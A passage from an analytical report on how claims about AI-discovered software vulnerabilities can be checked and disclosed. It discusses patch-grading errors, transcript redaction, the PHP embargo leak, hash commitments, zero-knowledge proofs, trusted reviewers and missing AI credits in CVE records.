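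Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking the supplied exploit does not prove that the flaw is fully fixed. Attackers can often reach the same flaw by another route, which the patch may leave open. For one of the six flaws, in the software library Spring AI, both models often neutralised certain characters in the user's input when they should have replaced the unsafe component that read it. Models given an exploit also had instructions to stop once their patch blocked it, so the 86% partly measures how often they reached that stopping point.

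Other evidence supports this caution. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that AI tools can stop a crash without fixing the bug and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, cites PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 tasks that checks whether a fix works beyond the example input. The best AI agent solved 59% of the tasks.

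The 26% is an average over six flaws, not a general rate. The clean rate for individual flaws ranged from 3% to 60%, and Trail of Bits puts the standard error of the average at about nine points. With only six values, that gives a 95% interval of roughly 26 ± 23 points, and generating thousands more patches for the same flaws would hardly narrow it. The team had also picked flaws with complicated fixes. 1Password stated this, but Wheeler notes that news summaries often left it out.

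The grading was also unreliable. The two models judged their own patches and each other's, and their grades matched human reviewers' in only 65.9% of the cases people checked. For the Linux flaw, the official fix used as the answer key contained a bug of its own. The models repeated that bug in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in 24. If the graders passed the other 224 as clean, the headline rate is almost four points too high. Some patches were instead marked down wrongly. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the verdicts on the ActiveMQ flaw penalised a change that the fix was supposed to make.

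flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* treats all this as deliberate deception. That is unfair to researchers who documented the grading failures in their own paper and released the files that let anyone confirm the 248. The blog's narrower complaint, that 1Password's post gave the headline without mentioning the 65.9%, is justified.

Neither percentage shows whether models are better or worse at this than people, because the study had no proper human comparison. Trail of Bits reports that in its consulting work, 283 of 2,265 first fixes by developers (12.5%) failed to resolve the reported flaw fully. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 14% of AI patches that failed to block the exploit, because the developers' fixes had to be complete and the AI patches only had to stop one attack. The developers also maintained the software, had detailed reports to work from, and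 were fixing whatever flaws the consultants had found, while the models were given six flaws chosen for their difficulty. Trail of Bits accepts that a direct comparison would need the same tasks and conditions.

Both companies had something at stake. 1Password was launching a research unit. Trail of Bits runs a patching programme with OpenAI, and the 1Password paper had criticised one of that programme's patches, a criticism Trail of Bits concedes was correct. The released files therefore matter more, because readers can use them to check the arithmetic without trusting either company.

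The files can't show what the researchers expected beforehand. Mierczuk and colleagues write that they predicted a failure rate above 30%. The current version of 1Password's post says the prediction was a success rate above 67%. The results match the first prediction and contradict the second. A plan registered in May, when the work began, would have shown which one the team started with.

### What a release can expose

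1Password could publish freely because its targets were open-source programs with public fixes. Publishing most security work carries more risk, even without counting any help it might give attackers.

A consultant's transcripts contain the client source code that the model read. Tool outputs are often more sensitive, because a routine command that prints a computer's settings can also print passwords and access keys, and a model testing a live website may pull up customers' names, messages or payments. Many bug-bounty programmes forbid researchers to disclose anything about a report without permission, sometimes even after the flaw is fixed, so a researcher who publishes a transcript may lose the reward and access to the programme.

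These are strong reasons to withhold material, because the harm falls on clients and customers who never agreed to it. The researcher can't waive other people's privacy to support a claim.

Protecting the researchers' own methods is a weaker reason to withhold transcripts, and it doesn't justify withholding the list of runs or the number of human messages. Staff privacy also matters, since a transcript shows when people worked and every question they typed, including the clumsy ones. A team should settle whether messages will be made public before the work starts, because someone who finds out later may reasonably object.

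### A redaction procedure

1. Store the original, unaltered, with its fingerprints, and redact a copy.
2. Cancel every password and access key that appears in the transcripts. Redaction sometimes misses one, and a cancelled key is harmless.
3. Run a program that searches for keys, names, email addresses and network addresses. Then have a person read everything intended for release, because a program won't recognise that a remark about "the hospital in Leeds" identifies the client.
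4. Replace each removed item with a label that says what it was, such as "client server 1", and use the same label every time the item appears. Readers can then still follow what the model did.
5. Never delete a whole entry. Keep its time, its sender and its length, so that the counts of runs, tool calls and human messages survive.
6. Treat human messages with special care. If a message contains a confidential hint, remove the confidential detail but state that it was a hint and what kind.
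7. Ask a colleague who did not do the redacting to try to recover something from the result, and to check that the remaining text still supports the claim.
8. Publish the number of redactions, sorted by reason, and name the person who approved them.

Redaction interferes with the chain of fingerprints, since a reader who lacks an entry can't recompute its fingerprint. The team can solve this, provided that it does so before the first run, by hashing each entry separately and chaining the results:

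$$d_i = H(r_i \,\|\, m_i), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, d_i)$$

where $r_i$ is a long random number stored with the entry. For an entry that it releases, the team publishes $m_i$ and $r_i$. For one that it withholds, it publishes only $d_i$. A reader can then verify the whole chain, including the places where text is missing. Without the random number, somebody could guess a short secret, such as a password, and test the guess against its fingerprint. Long tool outputs should go into the chain line by line, or one password will force the team to withhold a thousand harmless lines.

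A team could still remove an embarrassing hint and label it "client confidential". Someone outside the team has to see the original transcript to catch that.

### Who gets to see the record

Medicine has a similar problem with patient-level data, the records of each person in a trial. Outsiders need these records to redo an analysis, but an age, a rare disease and a hospital can together identify someone without a name. Since July 2018 the ICMJE journals have required trial reports to state whether the researchers will share such data and, if so, which data, when, with whom and for what purpose. The journals don't require researchers to share the data.

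Outsiders often apply for the data through a service such as Vivli or Yale University's YODA Project. They submit an analysis plan, sign an agreement to protect patients' privacy, and usually work in a secure online environment from which they can't copy individual records. This takes time and money, but it lets researchers examine data that nobody could responsibly put on a website. They also don't have to rely on a promise of "data available on request", which authors often fail to keep.

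Security teams have much the same choices.

| Choice | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public release, after redaction | Open-source target, fixed flaw, no personal data | Nobody can take it back if the redaction fails |
| Release to named reviewers | Client code, personal data or confidentiality terms that permit review | Readers have to trust the reviewers |
| Retention for audit | A contract or a law forbids sharing for now | Nobody checks unless somebody has the right to ask |

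A team can combine these approaches. Ana and Ben could publish the list of all 300 runs and the redacted transcript of the run that found the flaw, and let a reviewer examine the other 299. The reviewer doesn't need to read them all. Suppose she picks 30 of the 300 runs at random and finds no human hints in any of them. If 28 or more of the 300 had contained hints, a sample of 30 would have missed them all less than 5% of the time, so she can be fairly confident that fewer than one run in ten contained a hint. She should always read the successful run as well, because a hint there would matter more than many hints in the other runs.

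The team should name its reviewers and state who chose them, whether anyone paid them, and whether they saw the originals or a redacted copy. In the 1Password dispute, Hussain (2026) objects in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that the disputed paper called comments from three people in the industry "peer review". Their comments may have been excellent, but the term would have led readers to assume that a journal or conference had arranged the review.

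A team that keeps its records but doesn't release them should state how long it will keep them and who can demand to see them, such as the client, a regulator or the programme that paid the bounty. If privacy law requires it to delete personal data sooner, it can remove those entries and keep their fingerprints. NIST advises evaluators who can't share transcripts to describe the configurations they used and how they reviewed the transcripts for cheating. Ana and Ben would therefore report how many of the 300 runs somebody read, what the reviewers looked for and what they found.

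## Supporting a claim while the attack stays secret

Some security findings are dangerous to publish even when nobody's privacy is at stake. The details that let a reader confirm a flaw also let an attacker exploit it on any unpatched machine. Researchers call such information dual-use.

A team that withholds the details of an attack still has to give readers some reason to believe its claim. It can publish a hash commitment or a zero-knowledge proof, or ask a trusted reviewer to vouch for the finding. But first it has to decide what to hide, and the leak of two PHP flaws in October 2026 suggests that even a vague hint can reveal a lot.

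### The PHP leak

About 70% of websites run on PHP. On 11 August a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could run code on a PHP server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The fix changed 390 files, and nearly 100 vendors were working towards a joint release on 22 October. Until then they were under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaws secret.

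On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that supplies secured builds of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) relays an account from Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, that the company found the flaw that same night with its own tools and a frontier AI model, using a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP.

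Lorenc's story is itself a claim about AI, and it has little support. Barnes's summary includes no model name, number of runs or count of false alarms. Lorenc also had a motive to stress how easy the search was, because he used that to defend releasing Chainguard's fixed builds more than six hours before everyone else's. But the story is believable, since Calif and OpenAI had already found the flaw independently. The hint would also have made the search much cheaper, because someone who knows that a program has a serious flaw can keep paying for failed runs without wondering whether to give up and try another program.

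The public leak came four days later, at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, when the two CVE numbers began circulating online with a wrong release time and an inflated severity score, but no technical details. The PHP team moved the release forward by a day. At about 20:00, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, which revealed a little more, and copies spread after the company deleted it. Willison's *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”* quotes the PHP Foundation as saying that the video helped others develop exploits faster.

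The leak does not explain all the attacks. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), one of the early attempts that Amazon detected came four days before the fix. That was three days before the CVE numbers circulated. The outcome was better than many people had feared. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, says that people were probing servers before the release but that nobody had confirmed a working attack. By 30 October, Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the web had largely escaped a wave of mass hacks. The clearest harms were the rushed release and the hundreds of websites that companies and governments took offline that day (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

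Defenders also acted on bad information. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, found that the most repeated advice, to switch off one setting, addressed only one of the two flaws. For the other flaw, none of the write-ups he read mentioned the stopgap that PHP's advisory put first. Fake evidence also circulated. Volker Dusch, who worked on the fixes, told Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that several of the exploits people were showing off worked only against a modified copy of PHP.

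As with PHP, a small hint seems to have been enough in a case that Willison (2026) relays from Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. About ten minutes after developers shared a fix for discussion, a website began receiving probes for the kind of flaw the fix addressed. The timing could be a coincidence, since automated scanners probe websites all the time, but Madhavapeddy also showed that a slight hint can lead his own AI agents to the flaw.

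Until a fix is available, a team should withhold the project's name as well as the exploit. Even an announcement like "a critical flaw in PHP, details to follow" could help an attacker. Chainguard apparently needed less information than that to find a flaw.

### Details of a flaw and methods of search

The details of a flaw become less useful to attackers as users install the fix. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes current best practice as waiting 30 days after releasing a patch before publishing the full technical details. The wait protects users less than it used to, because a patch shows attackers what has changed and, according to Dusch, anyone can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before. But it still deters attackers who lack the skill or patience to work from the patch.

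A team may have good reason to keep a powerful search method secret long after it has published the flaw, because the prompt, scaffold or mathematical idea that exposed that flaw may expose others in programs that nobody has fixed.

Keeping a prompt secret protects nobody if someone can find the same flaw by giving a public model a simple request. A team can test this by giving the model a one-line request on the same code and comparing the results with those of its own method. If the secret method does little better, the team should publish it.

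A report can give readers much of what they need without revealing details of the flaw or a method. Wiz, a security company that reported further ways to exploit the PHP flaw, later published a short timeline. It found its first PHP vulnerability on 19 August with its own tool, Wiz Atlas, and two models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had confirmed attacks on two popular website systems by 21 August, and it reported the flaws on 24 August. None of this helps an attacker once the fix is out. Wiz could have added the number of runs and the hours people worked just as safely.

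### Hash commitments

A hash commitment lets a team fix what it knows now and reveal it later. The team writes a document $m$, such as a vulnerability report, and publishes only its fingerprint:

$$c = H(m)$$

Once the fix is out, the team releases $m$. Anyone can then compute the fingerprint again and check that it equals $c$.

Anthropic uses this method in the public ledger beside its dashboard, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. The hash function is SHA-3-512, which produces a 512-bit fingerprint. Finding two documents with the same fingerprint by brute force would take about $2^{256}$ attempts, far more than any computer could make, so Anthropic can't commit to one report and later open the entry with another. An outsider also can't work backwards from the fingerprint to the flaw. Even someone who had found the same flaw couldn't recognise it in the ledger without Anthropic's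 exact wording.

An entry goes through three stages:

1. Before Anthropic tells the maintainers, the ledger shows only the fingerprint and a commitment date. The newest entry on 2 November, for instance, began 7a7d464d009b and had the date 1 November.
2. Once Anthropic has sent its report, the ledger adds the discovery date, the status and the severity ratings. An entry from 31 October shows that both Claude and an outside firm rated the finding high.
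3. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic reveals the identifier, the project and the class of bug. One such finding is CVE-2026-5194, a flaw in how the wolfSSL library checks certificates.

Given the PHP leak, it is sensible to withhold the project's name until the third stage. An attacker who learns only that one of hundreds of projects has a serious flaw gains very little.

The date is the least reliable part of the ledger. Anthropic warns that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint or first listed it. A reader can therefore be sure only that the text existed by the time somebody outside Anthropic saved a copy of the ledger. A company can avoid this problem by sending each day's fingerprints to an independent archive or timestamping service.

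Even with a reliable date, a commitment doesn't establish that the flaw is real. A team can commit to any text, including a mistaken report, and readers can't tell from the fingerprint whether the flaw exists. A commitment is also only weak evidence that the flaw is new, because someone else may have found it earlier and said nothing. Nor does it show who or what found the flaw.

A dishonest team could exploit this by committing to hundreds of guesses and opening only the ones that turn out to be right. Readers should therefore count every entry. If $C$ is the number of commitments, $O$ the number opened, $W$ the number withdrawn and $S$ the number still sealed, then

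$$C = O + W + S$$

Suppose a team makes 200 commitments, opens 40, all of them real flaws, withdraws 110 and leaves 50 sealed. Only 20% of its commitments have been shown to describe real flaws so far, though the team could boast that every finding it opened was real. The share would rise to 45% if all the sealed findings were real, and could go higher only if some of the withdrawn ones were real too.

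Anthropic keeps withdrawn entries in the ledger and marks them, so readers can count them. But a withdrawal doesn't always mean the finding was false. A short reason beside each one, such as "false", "duplicate" or "re-entered", would let readers distinguish false findings from administrative changes without helping attackers.

The ledger is also limited to findings that Anthropic has sent or plans to send to maintainers, so it has fewer than a fifth as many entries as there are candidates from the models. A success rate calculated from the ledger is weak evidence about the other candidates.

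A commitment is more useful if the document also includes the contribution statement and the fingerprint of the run log. The team then can't change "found by Ana with help from a model" to "found autonomously" after the flaw becomes famous. The original statement could still be false, but the team had to write it before knowing which version would attract more attention. The sealed registration of a search campaign, discussed earlier, can work the same way.

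### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a secret works without revealing it. In a simple example from Trail of Bits, someone wants to prove that they know two numbers that add up to 5. They run a public program on their secret numbers, and special software produces a proof that the program ran correctly and output 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

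For a software flaw, the secret is the input that triggers it. The public program simulates the vulnerable software and checks whether the input makes that software do something forbidden. DARPA funded early work on this through its SIEVE programme. In 2021, teams from the companies Trail of Bits and Galois demonstrated such proofs for flaws in small programs.

The best-known recent case is Google's announcement on 31 March 2026 that it had designed two quantum circuits, or sequences of operations, for breaking the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects most cryptocurrencies (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). The circuits would need a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), about a twentieth of the previous requirement. No such machine exists yet. Google did not present the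 circuits as an AI discovery, but the case is a good test of the method.

Google withheld the circuits to avoid giving attackers instructions. It also had an unusual reason to offer some proof. Babbush and Neven argue that even an unfounded estimate of how easily someone could break a cryptocurrency can do damage, because the currency's value depends on public confidence.

Google's secret input was the circuit. The public program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked every answer, and counted the qubits and operations. Passing that many tests is strong evidence that a circuit works. If a circuit gave the wrong answer on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, it would pass all the tests with probability

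$$(1-\varepsilon)^{9{,}024}$$

For a circuit that is wrong on one input in a thousand, this is about 0.01%.

However, the proof covers only one component of the attack, a calculation that the full attack repeats many times. The estimates for the whole attack, including a running time of a few minutes, also depend on ordinary reasoning and on assumptions about future hardware, which readers have to judge for themselves.

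Two weeks later Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's.

| | Google's circuit with fewest gates | Google's circuit with fewest qubits | Trail of Bits' forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates (a costly operation) | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

Trail of Bits had found bugs in the public program that checked the circuit and counted its operations. It had made no breakthrough in quantum computing. Google's original verification software accepted the proof even though the secret circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates and broke a basic rule that every quantum circuit must obey.

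The cryptography worked as intended and proved that Google's program had produced this output from some secret input. But the output did not mean what it was supposed to mean. The zero in the table would have made any expert suspicious, but Trail of Bits could have chosen a more modest number, and then nobody could have told the forgery from a real improvement by looking at the proof.

Google has since patched the program, and Trail of Bits says Google's scientific claims are unaffected. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had released the program with good documentation. Anyone who publishes a zero-knowledge proof should also release and document the program, since a proof about a secret program would be worth very little.

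Outsiders openly reproduced the result within about two months of Google's announcement, so secrecy gained Google very little time. Their reproduction supports the claim better than the proof does, because experts can inspect an open circuit line by line. Trail of Bits had noted that publishing a result while keeping the attack secret signals confidence that nobody else will soon find it. Google's confidence was misplaced, though the early reproduction probably did little harm, since nobody has a machine that could run the attack.

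A proof about ordinary software can also reveal where to look for the flaw, because it hides the triggering input but the statement being proved is public. Suppose Calif had published a proof in August that it could take over a standard PHP server. The proof would have revealed nothing about the exploit, but anyone who read the statement would have known to search PHP, and Chainguard's experience suggests that this would have been enough to find the flaw. Such a proof is safer when the team shows it privately to someone who needs convincing, such as an insurer or a regulator. Maintainers rarely need one, since they have to see the flaw to fix it.

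The proof also doesn't show whether a person or a model found the secret input. In principle, a team could prove that a particular model produced a particular output from a given prompt. But the software has to prove every step of a computation, which takes a lot of computation even for small programs, and a large model performs an enormous number of steps. Such a proof would also leave out any work people did before writing the prompt.

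### Trusted reviewers

The third way is to show the secret attack to someone readers trust. This is how outsiders came to believe the most closely guarded AI security findings of 2026.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government but are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

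Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already confirmed the discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports a briefing on 3 December by Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer. He said the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid", and that it concerned algorithms now in use, which he would not name.

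This is good evidence that the finding is real and new, because the NCSC has the expertise to judge such a result and did not make the discovery itself. Whitehouse also said that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the finding, which makes it less likely that he was repeating a company's marketing.

Whitehouse's confirmation has limits. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin does not report whether British experts checked the mathematics. If they did not, the two governments' statements rest on a single review. Whitehouse also used the discovery to argue that his agency's deadlines for adopting post-quantum cryptography are not optional, so he had some interest in people taking it seriously.

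Whitehouse provided no evidence about AI and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The companies wrote that their researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", which would be true whether a model had produced the entire argument from a one-line request or expert cryptographers had steered it for months.

The companies have a better reason than most for withholding a full account of their effort. The PHP leak suggests that people search harder once they know there is something to find, and rivals and hostile governments would learn from a full account how much searching it takes. Even so, a reviewer could read the transcripts confidentially and publish one sentence about them, such as "the model proposed the central idea without a hint". STREAM already allows a similar arrangement for dangerous details.

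Secrecy also led to public speculation. Neither the companies nor the US government said which algorithms were affected, or whether the findings only weaken them or break them completely. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes how the speculation grew increasingly dire, including fears that banks were days or weeks from exposure.

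Anthropic's other cryptography research that week is a useful comparison. Rumours about it had circulated for two weeks, some falsely claiming that an AI had broken the widely used RSA system. On 30 November the company published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. By the next day, Martin (2026) could report in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the one new attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that the other three papers supported the security of these systems.

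Outside experts could settle that question in a day because they had the papers, which Anthropic could publish safely because the attack was so impractical. The secret weaknesses may be more practical to exploit. They lie in the mathematics, so maintainers can't patch them and users have to replace the affected algorithms. The NCSC's timetable allows until the end of 2030 for even the highest-priority systems, so the details could stay sensitive for years.

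Somebody else may well make the same discovery over such a long period. Two companies have already found weaknesses separately, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. Having two separate discoverers makes the findings more credible and the secret harder to keep.

### Which questions each method answers

| | Hash commitment | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
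| Is the finding real? | No evidence | Strong evidence for the exact statement proved | Strong evidence if the reviewer tested it |
| Is it new? | Shows that the team had the text by a certain date | Usually no evidence, since a known exploit would also pass | Good evidence, as far as the reviewer knows |
| What part did the AI do? | Prevents later changes to the team's account | No evidence in practice | Some evidence if the reviewer saw the transcripts |
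| What difference did the AI make? | Prevents later changes to a planned comparison | No evidence | Some evidence if there was a comparison to review |
| What readers have to trust | The date of the earliest outside copy | The program that checks the secret | The reviewer's skill and independence |

Google's proof is a partial exception in the second row. Google's circuits needed fewer resources than any published design, so the resource figures were themselves evidence of something new.

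None of the three methods alone can show what the AI contributed. Independent review comes closest, but only if the reviewer has access to the full run log and the people involved, and even then it can't make up for a missing baseline. Reviewers should therefore state which of the four questions they examined, and whether they tested the finding themselves, read the team's evidence or received a briefing. Without these details, "An independent expert confirmed our AI discovery" could mean only that the flaw exists.

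The methods work better together. Suppose Ana and Ben's flaw had let an attacker take over a computer instead of just crashing a library. Before telling anyone, they could commit to a single document containing the report, their contribution statement and the fingerprint of the log of all 300 runs. A reviewer could then reproduce the flaw and read the log, including every human message. While the details stayed secret, they could announce that they had found a serious flaw with a named model in 300 runs, attach the reviewer's statement and leave out the library's name. They probably wouldn't need a zero-knowledge proof, because the reviewer would have seen the exploit.

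They should also say when they will open the commitment, for example 30 days after the maintainers release a fix. For a weakness that takes years to remove, they could name an event instead, such as the end of support for the old algorithm. If the commitment is still sealed after that point and they haven't explained why, readers should stop counting it as support for the claim.

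## Where the disclosure is recorded and who checks it

The natural place for a contribution statement about a software flaw is the CVE record, because security tools, databases and researchers all draw on it. But credit to an AI is often lost between the finder and the databases, and nobody is responsible for asking for it.

### One credit on its way through the records

CVE-2026-34197 is a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. Naveen Sunkavally of the security firm Horizon3.ai found it after giving Claude a couple of basic prompts and a test server to check its findings on. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes him describing the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". This percentage has no unit either, but Sunkavally clearly thinks the model did most of the work.

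The CVE Program's official record, *CVE-2026-34197*, credits only Sunkavally, as the finder, and not Claude. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs and many scanning tools rely on, copies the record into its own format. That format has no field for credits, so the NVD's copy doesn't show even that Sunkavally found the flaw.

Nobody broke a rule, because under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, the written description of a flaw must not credit anyone, and the separate field for credits is optional. lmodel's *Enum*, a reference page for the record format, lists ten types of credit, including "finder", "reporter", "analyst" and "tool". The "tool" type is for tools used to discover or identify the flaw, so the record could have named Claude as a tool and Sunkavally as the finder.

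Readers would have learned little even from a "tool" credit, which looks the same whether a program flagged one suspicious line or did 80% of the work. The credit also has no field for the number of runs or for what people did.

The credits are also free text, so people describe the same kind of help in many ways. CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, an index kept by Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, includes "Claude Opus 5 (1M context)", "Claude and Ada Logics" and "The ASF using Claude Agents". One entry gives OpenAI's model and its reasoning level, while another just reads "OpenAI". Others name OpenAI employees, who may or may not have used a model. The index also lists "Codex GPT-5.5" and "Codex (GPT-5.5)" as two separate contributors. A program that counts AI credits will misread some of these entries.

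### How many records have credits at all

The best measurement comes from a message to oss-security, an open-source security mailing list. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, examined all 4,889 CVE records published over two weeks and found that 46.9% credited a person, an organisation or a tool. The share varied greatly between numbering authorities, the organisations that the CVE Program allows to publish records.

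| Numbering authority | Records | With credits |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 570 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 438 | 0 |
| Linux | 416 | 0 |
| Apache | 96 | 60 |
| Red Hat | 143 | 82 |
| VulnCheck | 473 | 434 |
| VulDB | 291 | 290 |
| WPScan | 342 | 342 |

Whether a record has a credit therefore depends heavily on who published it. GitHub is the oddest case because it asks reporters to accept their credit and displays it on its own web page for the flaw. Syed found 238 GitHub records whose web page credited someone, and none had the credit in the CVE record itself. A user had pointed out the problem in January 2023. GitHub answered that including credits would have made the project two to three times as much work, and the issue was still open in August 2026. The CVE format can hold credits, since the small Erlang Ecosystem Foundation included them in full in all 18 of its records.

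Syed then traced 43 records that did have credits into the NVD. All 43 were there, but none had kept its credits. The sample is small, but a larger one would have given the same result because the NVD's format has no field for credits. The NVD had already marked 14 of the records as analysed, so a processing delay doesn't explain the missing credits.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, replied that authorities may leave optional fields empty, and that many skip the credits field because of "squabbling" over who deserves the credit. Syed agreed that if such disputes are the reason, they explain GitHub's empty fields better than a badly built export does, and are an argument against making credits compulsory.

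It is a good argument against forcing an authority to decide who found a flaw. It is a weaker one against recording whether the finder used a model, because the reporter can supply that in one line without settling who deserves the honour. (AI companies might start squabbles of their own if "tool" came to seem like an insult.)

The loss at the NVD is easier to repair because a program can copy the credits field without manual analysis. NIST has little capacity for extra manual work. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026) explains that in April NIST stopped trying to add its own analysis to every record, after submissions had grown by 263% in five years. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* invited comments on the database until 13 October 2026, and Syed planned to raise the missing field there.

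### What missing credits do to the statistics

Any count of the flaws AI has found must start from these credits, or from what finders happen to say elsewhere. When Garrity began tracking Anthropic's discoveries for VulnCheck, he searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and got 75 results. Only 40 credited Anthropic or researchers affiliated with it. The rest included flaws in Anthropic's own products.

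His list later became one of two sources for a widely quoted statistic. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) combined it with a dataset from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and counted 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers are known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. VulnCheck compared this with its rate of 1.4% for all vulnerabilities and found no sign that flaws found with AI are inherently more likely to be exploited.

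VulnCheck doesn't explain how Berkeley decided which flaws to attribute to AI. It names ActiveMQ among the exploited products, so Sunkavally's flaw is probably one of the 14, although the flaw's CVE record doesn't mention Claude. If so, it was counted because he disclosed that he used Claude. If another researcher used Claude the same way but didn't disclose it, the flaw would be counted as found without AI.

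The 1.3% would still be right if credits were merely rare. It goes wrong if exploited flaws are more or less likely than others to get an AI credit. Let $r$ be the true share of AI-found flaws that attackers exploit, $c_e$ the chance that an exploited one appears on the combined list, and $c_u$ the same chance for an unexploited one. When $r$ is small, the share on the list is approximately

$$r \times \frac{c_e}{c_u}$$

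If exploited flaws are twice as likely as other flaws to be on the list, the true rate is about 0.7%. This is plausible because people write about exploited flaws and ask how somebody found them. If exploited flaws are half as likely to be on the list, the true rate is about 2.6%. This is also possible, since Microsoft's products are frequent targets and its CVE records contain no credits. Even with perfect crediting, chance would give 14 out of 1,061 a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 2.2%.

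A separate problem with the comparison to 1.4% is that the two rates are calculated differently. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws it newly listed as exploited by the number of CVE records published in the same six months. Of the 495 newly listed flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year before there was evidence of exploitation. The 1.3% is calculated from one group of flaws, most of them presumably recent, which attackers have had less time to use. The two rates could be close by coincidence. VulnCheck does warn that exploitation often comes to light long after publication.

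The 1.3% figure fairly describes only the flaws that somebody has publicly linked to AI. It is useful, but we can't tell from it whether AI discovery makes software more or less dangerous.

Other analysts count all CVE records instead of using the credits. Garrity found that Chrome's count had risen by 563% and GitHub's by 476% in the early months of 2026. He suspected AI but cautioned that it can't explain every such increase. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found a measurable acceleration over 18 months at only 24 of the 100 most prolific numbering authorities. The overall growth rate had already increased in October 2022, before any of today's models existed.

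The number of published records also depends on the people who argue about whether a report qualifies and work through the queue. Thousands of genuine AI findings can wait in that queue without affecting the total, which can also rise without any new discoveries when people clear a backlog. Credits would help to distinguish between explanations for a rise, but GitHub, which has one of the steepest increases, publishes none in its CVE records.

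### What existing rules ask for

The most detailed official vocabulary for declaring AI use is GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026). GCVE is a separate vulnerability catalogue, and version 1.2 of its annotation, from June 2026, has four levels of AI involvement:

- "none": nobody used AI or automated processing
- "assisted": AI helped, but a person remained the main author or decision-maker
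- "augmented": AI substantially enriched, transformed, classified or summarised the information
- "generated": AI produced the content with little or no human input

A second field records whether human review was absent, partial or full, and others give the model's name, version and provider. GCVE recommends the annotation but does not require it. A publisher can apply it to a whole record or to one part, such as the description.

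These labels describe how the information in the record was produced, not how the flaw was found, and would mislead anyone who used them as evidence of AI's role in discovery. If a person typed up the ActiveMQ record without help, the correct label would be "none", even though Claude did most of the searching. The correct label would be "generated" if a chatbot wrote the record for a flaw that a researcher found by hand.

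GCVE could fix this quite easily by adding "discovery" to the parts of the record that a publisher can label, and keeping the same levels. It already lets publishers declare that they used no AI, which De Bie had to ask mathematicians to do.

For a six-month trial, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies publish CVE records for flaws they discover. A company would have to provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, check for duplicates and notify the supplier before making the flaw public. It should also propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one.

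These requirements work well for the first two questions, whether a finding is real and whether it is new. Under the pilot's rules, companies also shouldn't assign an identifier when an attack would work only in an unsupported or unrealistic set-up, which might have kept some of curl's "just a bug" reports out of the catalogue. But a company wouldn't have to say which model it used, how many runs it made or what people contributed.

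The pilot could make CVE records weaker evidence. If a product's supplier isn't a numbering authority, the AI company could issue the identifier itself after 72 hours, provided that no other authority had done so. The company announcing the discovery would then also publish the record that seems to confirm it. The pilot doesn't require an outside validator, so one of the company's own employees could validate the finding. Anyone who counts an AI company's CVE records should therefore separate those the company published itself from those published by others.

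The Eclipse Foundation's list for bug reporters, described earlier, comes closest to covering effort.

| | Is the finding real? | What the AI did | Model and version | Effort | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Program's rules | "Reasonable evidence" | Optional "tool" credit | Only if someone types it into the credit | No | No |
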